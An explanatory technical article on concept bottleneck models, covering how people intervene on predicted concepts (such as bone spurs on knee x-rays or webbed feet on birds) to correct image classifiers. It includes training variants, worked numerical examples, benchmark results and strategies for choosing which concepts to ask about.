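# Concept intervention: correcting image classifiers by changing the concepts they predict

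## What is a concept intervention, and which classifiers allow one?

A concept intervention is a change that a person makes to an intermediate value inside an image classifier, so that the classifier recomputes its answer from the changed value. Suppose a radiologist uses a model to help grade a knee x-ray for osteoarthritis. The model returns a severe grade along with the findings that led to it, including a bone spur. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artefact, so she sets that value to "absent", and the model recomputes a lower grade. She does not retrain the model, edit the image or enter the grade herself.

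Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, described this case and gave the classifiers that permit it their current name. A concept, in this usage, is a human-readable property of an image that a model represents explicitly, such as "bone spur" or "webbed feet". A concept bottleneck model (CBM) works in two steps. A concept detector $g$ maps the image $x$ to a list of concept values, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. A label predictor $f$ then maps that list to the label, so the whole model is

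$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

The detector $g$ is a large, opaque neural network. The label predictor $f$ is usually small, often a single linear layer whose weights anyone can read. "Bottleneck" refers to the restriction that the image influences the label only through the concept values. Overwriting an entry in $\hat{c}$ therefore replaces the only value $f$ receives for that concept.

### Why an ordinary classifier offers no handle

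An end-to-end classifier goes from pixels to label through layers of numbers that nobody has matched to concepts such as bone spurs. Those numbers, the network's internal activations, may well contain information about spurs, and researchers can look for it with a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a concept from the activations. When Koh and colleagues tried this on standard networks, the probes got about 9% of bird attributes wrong, against 3% for a CBM, and did worse on x-ray findings too. The bigger problem is that even a perfect probe doesn't show which activations to alter to change how the network treats the spur without changing anything else.

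Some models predict concepts as a CBM does but don't fully support concept interventions. A multi-task network predicts the concepts and the label side by side from the same internal features. Its user sees a list of findings next to a grade, as the radiologist did, but the network doesn't compute the grade from the findings, so editing a finding doesn't change the grade. Other models give $f$ the concept values and also pass it further information from the image through an extra path, called a residual channel. Designers add one when their list of concepts is too short to determine the label. Editing a concept in these models can change the label, but if the radiologist deletes the spur from the list, the residual channel may still carry the evidence that made $g$ report it.

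A classifier allows concept interventions if it computes the label from the concept values alone. The input need not be an image. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that some software pipelines now have the same structure, in which a language model answers a fixed set of questions about an input and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

The wiring guarantees that an edit reaches $f$, but not that a concept's value means what its name suggests. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* that a detector for "has stripes" may respond to another texture or to the background. Users of a standard CBM have no way to check this.

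### From attributes to bottlenecks

The two-step design predates deep learning's dominance in computer vision. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 small classifiers for describable traits such as "eyeglasses" or "round face". A final classifier compared the scores from two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. This cut the error rate on the standard benchmark by about 24% relative to the best earlier system. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used descriptions based on 85 attributes, in place of training images, to recognise animals the system had never seen.

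Soon after, *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010) presented a bird-identification system modelled on the game of twenty questions. The system asks the user about visible attributes and combines the answers, some of them wrong, with its own analysis of the photograph. This is close to a concept intervention, but the answers serve as additional evidence, whereas an intervention replaces a value the model has already predicted.

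End-to-end networks then overtook attribute-based systems in accuracy, and for most of a decade the attribute-based design was used mainly in niches such as learning from very few examples. Koh and colleagues revived it with a simple method that can be applied to any neural network. They resize one of the network's layers so that it has one unit per concept, and add a penalty during training whenever a unit differs from the annotated value of its concept. They also made editing concepts, which earlier work had hardly studied, their main focus.

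### Where the concepts come from

This method needs training images with concept labels as well as the final label. The direct way to get concept labels is to pay people to annotate the images, which costs roughly 50 times as much for 50 concepts as for one. Few datasets have both kinds of label. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 CBM papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used the same dataset, CUB.

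CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 attributes such as wing colour and bill shape. A single crowdworker, not a birder, supplied each annotation, and the labels are noisy. For example, one worker might call a belly "red" and another might call it "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. They kept the 112 attributes that survived this vote in at least ten species. The vote removes noise, but the "true" value of a concept in many CUB experiments is then the value for the species, which may be false of the bird in the picture if, for example, it is a juvenile or the duller sex. Because these values depend only on the species, an oracle (a simulated helper who always supplies the annotated value)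 also reveals information about the answer that a real person looking at the photograph would not always have.

OAI, a dataset from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, avoids this problem because radiologists assessed each x-ray individually, so two knees with the same grade can have different findings. It holds 36,369 knee x-ray observations from 4,172 patients. The label is a four-level severity grade, and the concepts are ten findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The concept data is still flawed because a single reader assessed most of the findings, and patients who never reached the threshold for osteoarthritis were mostly not assessed, so researchers fill in zeros for them.

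Instead of paying people, researchers can have other models propose the concepts, label them, or both. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They discarded phrases that were long, redundant or too close to the name of a class. Then they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to rate each remaining concept on each training image, and trained the concept layer to match those ratings. Their CBM for ImageNet, a collection of over a million everyday images, had 4,505 concepts and reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% for the standard network. Asking what is commonly seen around a class can add its surroundings to the concept list, since water, for example,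 is a natural answer for a duck.

Later papers use different sources for the concepts and labels. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to propose concepts for chest x-rays and a version of CLIP trained on medical images to label the x-rays. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) took its image labels from an open-source object detector.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared machine-made concept labels with human annotations in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* and found that label quality depended heavily on the dataset. On CUB, the best labeller reached 97% precision (roughly, how many of its labels were right) and 90% recall (how many of the annotators' labels it recovered). On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the best reached 69% and 67%. On simple computer-rendered shapes, the best scored barely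 above 30% on both, probably because such images look unlike anything in its training data. These were small models, chosen for cost, and larger ones may do better. The finding more likely to last is that CBMs trained on poor concept labels often predicted the final label about as well as CBMs trained on human ones. High accuracy on the final label is therefore no evidence that the concepts are sound, and a person who corrects an unsound concept is changing a value that doesn't represent what its name suggests.

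A compromise is to have experts label a small sample. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical interpolation to spread these labels to similar images. The resulting concepts were more accurate than those of purely machine-labelled CBMs, even when experts had labelled only 1% of the data.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Given images $x$, concept labels $c$ and final labels $y$, there are three standard ways to fit $g$ and $f$. They differ in what $f$ receives as input during training, which matters a good deal for interventions.

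In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the annotated concepts from images, and $f$ learns to predict the label from the annotated concepts, $f(c) \to y$. When the model is used, $f$ instead receives the imperfect estimates $g(x)$, which it was not trained on.

In sequential training, $g$ learns first in the same way, and $f$ then learns to predict the label from $g$'s outputs, $f(g(x)) \to y$. This lets $f$ adapt to $g$'s errors, for instance by giving little weight to a concept that $g$ often gets wrong.

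Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

where $L_Y$ measures the error in the label, $L_C$ the error in each concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much concept accuracy counts. As $\lambda$ approaches zero the concept labels stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network. As $\lambda$ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. In between, $g$ can bend its concept values towards whatever helps $f$ predict the label.

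Koh and colleagues compared all three with a standard network, before anyone intervened:

| Training | $f$ learns from | Species errors (CUB) | Grade error (OAI, on a 0–3 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | annotated concepts | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | outputs of a finished $g$ | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | outputs of $g$, while $g$ adapts | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | no concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

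The bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy on x-rays, but on birds it lowers accuracy by two to seven percentage points, and joint training recovers most of that loss. However, the joint model on CUB used $\lambda = 0.01$, which leaves $g$ a lot of freedom and makes interventions work less well. A person who corrects a concept supplies the annotated value, which is the kind of input an independently trained $f$ learned from. A sequentially or jointly trained $f$ learned from the detector's raw scores, which have a different distribution and, under joint training, may also carry extra information about the label (leakage). The model that is most accurate without intervention may therefore not be the one that responds best to correction.

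### Corrections, what-if changes and the world

The radiologist's edit was a correction, because she set a concept to its true value for the image. She could also have made a what-if change, setting "bone spur" to "present" on a knee that has none, to see how far the grade would rise. Both use the same arithmetic, but a correction is meant to make the label more accurate, whereas a what-if change has no correct label because the knee it describes does not exist. The purpose of a what-if change is to learn about the model, for example that it would not have predicted severe arthritis without the narrowed joint space.

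Both kinds of edit bypass $g$. Skirzyński and colleagues distinguish them from altering the image itself, for example by digitally enhancing faint dots in a photograph of a skin lesion until the detector detects them. An altered image runs through the whole model, including the detector.

None of these procedures does anything to the patient, but it is easy to confuse changing a concept's value in the model with changing the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling. Suppose swelling is closely correlated with the severity of arthritis but does not cause it, so that inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not cause osteoarthritis. A CBM can still make good use of "swelling" as a concept. If $g$ misses the swelling in an image, correcting the value will tend to make the predicted grade more accurate, since swelling is evidence of the disease. A what-if change that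 removes the swelling will lower the predicted grade, but a doctor who therefore treated the swelling in the hope of curing the arthritis would be mistaken, however accurate $f$ and $g$ were.

Swelling is a sign of the disease wherever the disease occurs, but some concepts predict the label only because of how someone assembled the dataset. The usual test case is Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of CUB photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. The background is therefore a spurious concept, because it goes with the label in the training data even though a picture of a waterbird need not contain water.

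Bird type and background together define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. Average accuracy barely registers a group of that size. When Sagawa and colleagues compute the average, they weight each group by its share of the training data, so a classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose little more than one percentage point. They therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy within whichever group the classifier handles worst:

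$$\min_{\text{groups}} \; \Pr(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{group}).$$

A standard network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people in the training data were men. The same kind of network scored 94.8% on average on this task and 41.1% on its worst group.

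## What is computed when a person changes a concept value?

Take a toy CBM that decides whether a photograph shows a waterbird. It has three concepts, and its label predictor multiplies each concept value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$s = 2 \times \text{webbed feet} + 1 \times \text{hooked beak} + 3 \times \text{water background} - 2.5$$

The logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability. The model predicts "waterbird" when the probability is above 0.5, that is, when the score is above zero. The weights are invented, but a model could easily learn a large weight for the background from a dataset like Waterbirds, where the background nearly always matches the label.

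Now somebody photographs a waterbird in a forest. The bird's feet are in shadow, so the detector gives "webbed feet" a value of only 0.2. It gives "hooked beak" 0.6 and "water background" 0. The model answers "landbird". A person who can make out the webbing sets "webbed feet" to 1, and the model recomputes the score:

| | Weight | Detected value | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
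| Webbed feet | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Hooked beak | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Water background | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | | | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| **Score** | | | **−1.5** | **0.1** |
| **Probability of waterbird** | | | **0.18** | **0.52** |

The correction added $2 \times (1 - 0.2) = 1.6$ to the score, barely enough to flip the label. For any linear label predictor, changing concept $j$ from $\hat{c}_j$ to $c_j$ changes the score by $w_j (c_j - \hat{c}_j)$, where $w_j$ is the concept's weight. The other concepts' values don't affect this amount, but they do affect how much the probability changes. For example, adding 1.6 to the score of a bird with a probability of 0.95 would raise that probability only to 0.99. If $f$ has several layers, as in the x-ray model of Koh and colleagues, the other values can also affect how much a correction changes the score.

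Everything else in the model stays the same. "Hooked beak" is still 0.6, even if that value is wrong. The weights don't change either, so the detector would probably give a similarly low value for the feet in a second photograph of the same bird in the same shadow.

### Binary values, logits and groups

The toy model passes probabilities to $f$, but some CBMs first round each one to 0 or 1. The forest bird would then have no webbed feet and a definite hooked beak, which happens to give the same score of −1.5. Correcting the feet from 0 to 1 would raise the score to 0.5, a probability of 0.62. Confirming a value that is already right changes nothing in a binary model, but it can change the score in a model that uses probabilities. For example, confirming the hooked beak would raise its value from 0.6 to 1 and add 0.4 to the score. The x-ray findings in OAI are graded, not marked present or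 absent, so the radiologist's grade replaces the predicted one.

Many classifiers pass $f$ values that are harder to replace with a person's answer. In the sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues, $f$ receives logits, which are unbounded scores $\hat{\ell}_j$ that the logistic function would turn into probabilities. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so there is no finite value to copy in for "present". Koh and colleagues instead use the logits that the detector produced for that concept on the training images, setting the value to their 95th percentile if the concept is present and their 5th percentile if it is absent. If these percentiles for "webbed feet" are 3 and −6, then "present" enters the model as 3, a probability of 0.95, and "absent" enters as −6, a probability of 0.002.

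The choice of percentile is arbitrary and works poorly for rare concepts. In the version of CUB that Koh and colleagues used, the rarest concepts belong to ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of the images. For such a concept, the 95th percentile falls near the border between images that have it and images that don't, so a person who answers "present" may supply a borderline score. They suspected that the percentile method partly explained why corrections helped these models less than independently trained ones. They retrained the joint model so that $f$ received probabilities, which a person can overwrite directly. Corrections then worked better, but the species error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

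CUB has separate concepts for a red wing, a black wing and so on. If a person set "black wing" to 1 and "red wing" stayed at 0.7, $f$ would receive a combination that the person never meant. Koh and colleagues therefore assume that the person names the wing colour once, and they set all the wing-colour concepts together. They don't change a value if the photograph doesn't show that part of the bird. Grouping is still common, for instance in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), so a single reported "intervention" on CUB usually sets several concept values. Concepts outside the group keep their predicted values, except in models such as those of *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which pass a change on to related concepts.

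Some newer models shift a concept value instead of replacing it. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) suppresses a concept by subtracting a fixed amount from its value. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* adds the same amount to every concept that the image labels mark as present, then rescales all the concept values. A shift preserves part of the detector's mistake, since a concept that started too low ends up lower than one that started at the right value. When the edited values go up, the rescaling also shrinks the values of concepts that nobody edited. On CUB, the mild version of this edit corrected 61% of the wrong predictions but also changed 10% of the right ones, and stronger edits changed considerably more of the right ones.

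The multimodal model also lets a person edit a weight instead of one of the image's concept values. The model compares the image's concept values with a list for each class, which it computes from the class name and which serves as $f$'s weights. It labeled one image "barbershop" because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although no such sign was visible. The researchers fixed this by setting the concept to 0 in the list for the class, not in the list for the image. If they left this change in place, it would affect every image the model compared with "barbershop".

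### Concepts as pairs of vectors

When the concept list is incomplete, single numbers may not carry everything that $f$ needs to predict the label. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept more room. A concept embedding model computes two vectors for every concept, $\hat{c}_i^{+}$ for "present" and $\hat{c}_i^{-}$ for "absent", and a probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present. The label predictor receives a mixture:

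$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\, \hat{c}_i^{+} + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, \hat{c}_i^{-}$$

For the forest bird, $\hat{p}_i$ for "webbed feet" is 0.2, so the mixture is one-fifth "present" vector and four-fifths "absent" vector. A person who answers "present" sets $\hat{p}_i$ to 1, and $f$ then receives only the "present" vector for that concept. On CUB each vector has 16 entries, so the 112 concepts supply $f$ with 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

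The person chooses between the two vectors but does not control their contents. The network computes both from the image, so the "present" vector for webbed feet can differ between a duck and a gull, and it can encode information unrelated to feet. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found signs of such extra information when they plotted the vectors for "has white wings". The vectors formed two clear clusters, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without, but within each cluster, vectors for birds of the same species lay close together. *V-CEM* (2025) describes these models as basing their decisions on raw input data as well as on concept predictions.

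A test with deliberately wrong answers supports the same conclusion. As simulated users set more concepts to wrong values, ordinary CBMs quickly lost accuracy, while the embedding model lost little after a few mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the embedding model tolerates mistakes better because even the wrong vector carries useful information about the label. If so, a person who changes the value of "webbed feet" replaces less of the model's evidence than that name implies.

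Swapping vectors works best if the model was trained with such swaps. Otherwise, $f$ receives only mixtures during training, never the pure vectors that a person's answer produces. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore replaced each $\hat{p}_i$ with the annotated value with probability 0.25 during training. The resulting model responded much better to corrections, but ordinary CBMs trained the same way showed no such benefit.

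Espinosa Zarlenga, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, took this further with a formula that covers both kinds of model. Let $\mu_i$ be 1 if the person intervenes on concept $i$ and 0 if not, and let $c_i$ be the value the person supplies. The program replaces $\hat{p}_i$ in the mixture with

$$\mu_i c_i + (1 - \mu_i)\, \hat{p}_i.$$

If the "present" vector is the number 1 and the "absent" vector is the number 0, this is the ordinary overwrite from the waterbird example. Because the formula represents the choice of concept as a number, the training procedure can calculate how that choice affects the final error and learn which concepts to ask about. The researchers simulated sequences of interventions during training. To train the model to use interventions well, they penalised a wrong label more heavily after a sequence than before it, by a factor of 1.1 for each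 intervention.

The 2022 experiments also included models with a residual channel, which is a set of extra units without concept labels alongside the named concepts. These models were accurate, but correcting their concepts had little effect on accuracy because a correction doesn't change the extra units. The information left in those units can even cause setting a concept to its true value to make the prediction worse.

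### Editing a caption

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list of concepts with ordinary language. A multimodal language model first describes each image, usually in five captions of varying style. A filter replaces the names of classes and broader categories with neutral words, so that the captions can't simply state the label. A separate text classifier, which never receives the pixels, then predicts the label from each caption and averages the scores.

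A person intervenes on this model by changing the text. If the captions of the forest bird don't mention its feet, the person can add "webbed feet" and run the text classifier again. The effect of a phrase depends on the other words in the caption, so there is no fixed weight, such as 2, to look up.

To test such edits, Cagliyan and colleagues took images from the 20 classes the model most often misclassified in each of three datasets. They added one phrase to every caption of an image and did not change the classifier. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5% on CUB, from 62.3% to 75.2% on a set of everyday objects and animals, and from 60.6% to 72.8% on a set of flowers.

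A user who describes what is visible without knowing the species might help much less than these gains suggest. The program chose the phrase from the concepts that count most towards the correct class, so it needed the correct class as input. The phrase also describes the class and may not be true of the particular photograph. The experiment does show that the classifier responds to small edits of its text.

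Adding a phrase also doesn't remove any of the existing text. If a caption already mentions a slender, pointed beak and the person adds "hooked beak", the classifier receives both descriptions, along with any mention of the forest. The person can delete the conflicting words, but first has to find them in all five captions.

### Editing a network that has no concept layer

An ordinary end-to-end classifier has no concept list or caption to edit, and a probe alone doesn't show which activations to change. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) searches for the smallest change to the activations that makes the probe's predictions match the concept values the person chose.

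Cut the network at one of its layers. The part before the cut, $h$, turns the image into activations $z = h(x)$, and the part after it, $u$, turns the activations into the label, $\hat{y} = u(z)$. The first step is to train a probe $q$ that predicts the concepts from $z$, using a small set of images with concept labels. The person then supplies concept values $c'$, and the program looks for new activations

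$$z' = \arg\min_{\tilde{z}} \; \lambda\, L_C\big(q(\tilde{z}),\, c'\big) + d(z, \tilde{z}).$$

$L_C$ measures how far the probe's predictions are from the person's values. $d$ is the distance from the original activations, normally the straight-line distance, and $\lambda$ here sets the weight of agreement with the person relative to staying close to those activations. If the person changes only some of the concepts, $c'$ contains the probe's predictions for the others, so the search also favors keeping those predictions unchanged. The program starts at $z$ and improves it in small steps, and then $u$ computes the label from the result, $z'$.

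A made-up network with two activations shows how this can succeed or fail. Let $z = (-1,\ 0.25)$, and let the probe's score for "webbed feet" be $3z_1 + 4z_2$. The score is −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12. The person answers "present", and suppose the program aims for a score of 2, a probability of 0.88. The smallest change to $z$ that reaches this score is in the direction of the probe's weights, (3, 4), and gives $z' = (-0.52,\ 0.89)$. If $u$ bases its waterbird score on $z_2$, that score goes up, as the person intended. If $u$ uses $4z_1 - 3z_2$ instead, the label doesn't change even though the probe now detects webbed feet, because this quantity is −4.75 both before and after the edit.

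### Training a network to respond

To measure how well a network responds, Laguna and colleagues define its intervenability as the average drop in the label error $L_Y$ when someone supplies concept values:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, L_Y(u(z),\, y) - L_Y(u(z'),\, y) \,\big].$$

Interventions help more when this number is larger, and they do harm when it is negative. Laguna and colleagues also use this idea to fine-tune the network after its normal training. On a small set of images with concept labels, the program sets a random half of the concepts to their true values, finds $z'$, and adjusts $u$ so that it predicts the right label from $z'$. It repeats this many times while $h$ and the probe stay fixed. In the two-activation example, $u$ would learn to use the direction (3, 4). On artificial data, interventions still had a clear effect with only 50 labelled examples for the probe and the fine-tuning.

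Results on images varied by dataset. Animals with Attributes 2 contains 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes. Supplying the true attributes improved the network's predictions even without fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning the network did better than a CBM. On CUB, fine-tuning also made corrections much more effective, but it noticeably lowered the network's performance without intervention. The method also worked on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, and on ImageNet. For both, GPT-3 supplied the concepts, CLIP supplied the concept labels, and the network was built on the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers did not have enough computing power to rebuild a network of that size as a CBM, which is one practical reason to edit an existing one.

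The results were different for chest x-rays, where the concepts were 13 attributes such as fracture and fluid around the lungs, and the label was whether the x-ray showed any finding. Before fine-tuning, the networks did not benefit from true concept values. Laguna and colleagues suggest that these networks may rely less on the named attributes, which would make them resemble the toy network whose label didn't change. After fine-tuning, they responded to true concept values better than CBMs did. On one of the two x-ray datasets, their predictions without any intervention also improved. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original network and 0.765 for the CBM.

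Some of these tests are easier than they sound. The animal dataset assigns attributes by species, as CUB does, so the true values nearly identify the species. The chest x-ray label is a yes-or-no summary of findings much like the ones the helper supplies. It is therefore surprising that the original x-ray networks failed to respond, and less surprising that networks could learn to. A fine-tuned network's response to "fracture" is evidence only about that network, since the original may have ignored fractures altogether.

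The search settings also affect the results. A higher $\lambda$ made interventions more effective, but on artificial data it also pushed many edited activations outside the range that real inputs produce. When Laguna and colleagues measured distance by the angle between activation vectors instead of in a straight line, interventions on the untuned animal network slightly reduced one measure of its accuracy.

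The distance term is meant to preserve whatever the person did not ask to change, but it also preserves information that the probe doesn't measure. If the background is not among the concepts, information about the forest mostly stays in $z'$. If the probe picks up only part of the network's evidence about webbed feet, the rest stays too and may still count against the person's answer. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measured how completely edits to language models changed the intended property and how well they left other properties alone. Methods that changed the property more completely tended to disturb others, while linear methods that erase a property from the activations disturbed little else but left much of the property behind.

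### Editing features that nobody labelled

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can be trained without concept labels. It is a second network that converts a layer's activations into a long list of feature values, most of them zero for any one image, and can convert the list back into activations. Researchers look at the images that activate a feature most strongly to work out what it might represent. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used such features to edit what a vision model computes for one part of an image, whereas a CBM usually has one value per concept for the whole image.

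*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the idea to an aircraft classifier. The procedure sets one feature to zero, either only at the location where it is strongest or at all 49 locations in a 7 × 7 grid. It then converts the feature list back into activations and runs the rest of the classifier. The conversion is imperfect and can change the prediction even without an edit, so the experiment included runs that converted the activations without editing anything. Other runs suppressed a random feature for comparison. An overwrite in a CBM needs no control for conversion, because the other concept values reach $f$ exactly as the detector produced them.

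## How much does accuracy improve, and after how many corrections?

Koh and colleagues reported in 2020 that correcting two of the ten findings on a knee x-ray cut a CBM's typical error by about a quarter. On bird photographs, a CBM's accuracy didn't rise much until they had corrected several groups of concepts. Later researchers have tried to reach the same accuracy with fewer questions to the person correcting the model, either by choosing the questions better or by letting one answer change several concept values.

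### The first results

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections on the OAI x-rays by replacing the model's predicted findings with the radiologists' readings. They used separate validation images to choose one order for correcting the ten findings, and followed it for every x-ray, even when the model had already got a finding right. They measured the root mean squared error (RMSE), a typical distance between the predicted and true grades that gives large misses extra weight. After two corrections, it fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a grading scale from 0 to 3.

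Independently trained models gained the most, as expected, because they were trained on annotated values. They had a lower error than sequential and joint models when all ten findings were corrected, but a slightly higher error without corrections. They might therefore suit a clinic where radiologists check every x-ray better than one that relies on the model alone.

Good accuracy before any correction is a poor guide to how much corrections will improve a model. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three layers of $f$ with a single linear layer, the error before corrections stayed about the same, but corrections reduced it less, for reasons they could not explain. In one joint model trained with too little weight on concept accuracy, corrections even raised the error slightly.

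On CUB, the oracle corrected one concept group at a time, in random order. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups. A random order wastes some corrections. If the two likeliest species are both gulls with grey wings, for example, correcting the wing colour doesn't help to tell them apart. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) later found that their sequential CBM needed corrections to 13 of the 28 groups to go from about 68% to 90% accuracy, even though they corrected the concepts with the most uncertain predictions first.

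These results are an optimistic estimate of how much human corrections would help, because the oracle never makes a mistake. On CUB, a complete set of the oracle's species-level answers identifies the species, so near-perfect accuracy after many corrections is partly a result of how the data is labeled. On OAI, radiologists use the same kinds of findings to assign the grade, so the true findings reveal a lot about the grade. Koh and colleagues thought a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said that showing this would take more careful human studies.

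### Correcting many concepts at once

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested corrections on a much larger scale, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images as well as the CUB test set. It used the mild edit described earlier, which simultaneously raises all the concepts labelled as present, so it reports accuracy only before and after the whole edit, not after one or five corrections.

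| | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the edit | 81.74% | 76.46% |
| Accuracy after the edit | 87.06% | 83.16% |
| Wrong predictions that became right | 41.08% | 60.67% |
| Right predictions that became wrong | 2.67% | 9.92% |
| Accuracy after a shuffled edit | 81.08% | 53.54% |

The edit improved accuracy overall, but it also made many correct predictions wrong. On CUB, it fixed about 830 predictions and broke about 440, or roughly one for every two it fixed. On ImageNet, it fixed about 3,750 and broke about 1,090. The damage looks smaller in percentages because the model started with many more right predictions than wrong ones.

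As a control, the shuffled edit raised as many concept values per image as the real edit, and raised each concept's value as often overall, but it assigned the labels to the wrong concepts. Accuracy fell slightly on ImageNet and by 23 percentage points on CUB. The gain from the real edit therefore depended on which concepts the program raised.

However, the labels themselves may have contained information about the true class. The researchers made them by running an object detector on each image, but only for concepts on the list for the image's true class. For a goldfish image, they checked for concepts like orange fins but never for a beer glass's handle. Every concept marked as present therefore came from the correct class's list. A person who doesn't know the class can't restrict their answers in this way.

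Another experiment in the same work suggests that much of the gain comes from information about the true class. Deleting every concept value outside the true class's list raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%. This was most of the improvement seen with the real edit, even though the deletion used no information about which listed concepts were visible in the image. The shuffled control can't separate the two sources of information, because shuffling destroys both the link to the true class and the link to what is visible.

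The program also replaced all the concept values with the labels' zeros and ones, which is closer to the usual overwrite. Accuracy dropped to 49.4% on ImageNet and 58.6% on CUB. Many of the zeros were probably wrong. People checked a sample of concepts that the model gave high values but the detector had never looked for, and judged 73% of them to be present. The drop is therefore better evidence of incomplete labels, and of a change in the kind of input $f$ receives, than of what an accurate helper could achieve.

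### Choosing what to ask

A person won't usually answer 28 questions about one photograph, so their order matters. The simplest rule is to ask first about the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Singhi and colleagues found this rule much better than a random order. But a concept can be uncertain without mattering to the label. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared a range of rules, including some that take the label into account.

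One such rule estimates how much an answer would change the prediction. Let $\hat{p}_j$ be the detector's probability for concept $j$ and $\hat{y}$ the current probability of the label. The program recomputes the label twice, once with the concept set to present ($\hat{y}_{j=1}$) and once with it set to absent ($\hat{y}_{j=0}$). It then weights each change by how likely the detector considers that answer. If the size of the change is simply the difference in probability, the expected change is

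$$\hat{p}_j\,\big|\hat{y}_{j=1} - \hat{y}\big| + (1 - \hat{p}_j)\,\big|\hat{y}_{j=0} - \hat{y}\big|.$$

The waterbird in the forest shows how the two rules can disagree. The toy model gave it a score of −1.5, which is a probability of 0.18. The possible answers would have these effects:

| Concept | Detected value | Probability of waterbird if "present" | Probability of waterbird if "absent" | Expected change |
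|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Hooked beak | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Water background | 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 |

For webbed feet, the calculation is 0.2 × (0.52 − 0.18) + 0.8 × (0.18 − 0.13), or about 0.11. The uncertainty rule would select the hooked beak, because its value, 0.6, is closest to 0.5, but neither answer about the beak would change the label. The expected-change rule selects the feet. The person answers "present", and the prediction changes to "waterbird".

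Expected information gain is a related rule that picks the question expected to leave the least uncertainty about the label. Here it also picks the question about the feet, which is expected to reduce that uncertainty by about 0.04 bits, compared with almost nothing for the question about the beak.

All these rules rely on the detector's probabilities. The water background has the largest weight in the toy model, but its detected value is 0, so its expected change is also 0. If the detector had missed a lake behind the trees, neither rule would select the water background for checking. The rules rank a concept last when its probability is wrong but close to 0 or 1, although correcting it might help the most.

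Some questions also take more effort to answer than others. A person may recognise a beak at a glance but have to zoom in to check the feet. If the feet take twice as long, the expected change per unit of time is 0.055 for the feet and 0.07 for the beak, so the beak is now the better choice. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2023) proposed a policy that takes this effort into account. In medicine the differences can be much larger, since one finding may be visible on the x-ray while another requires a new test.

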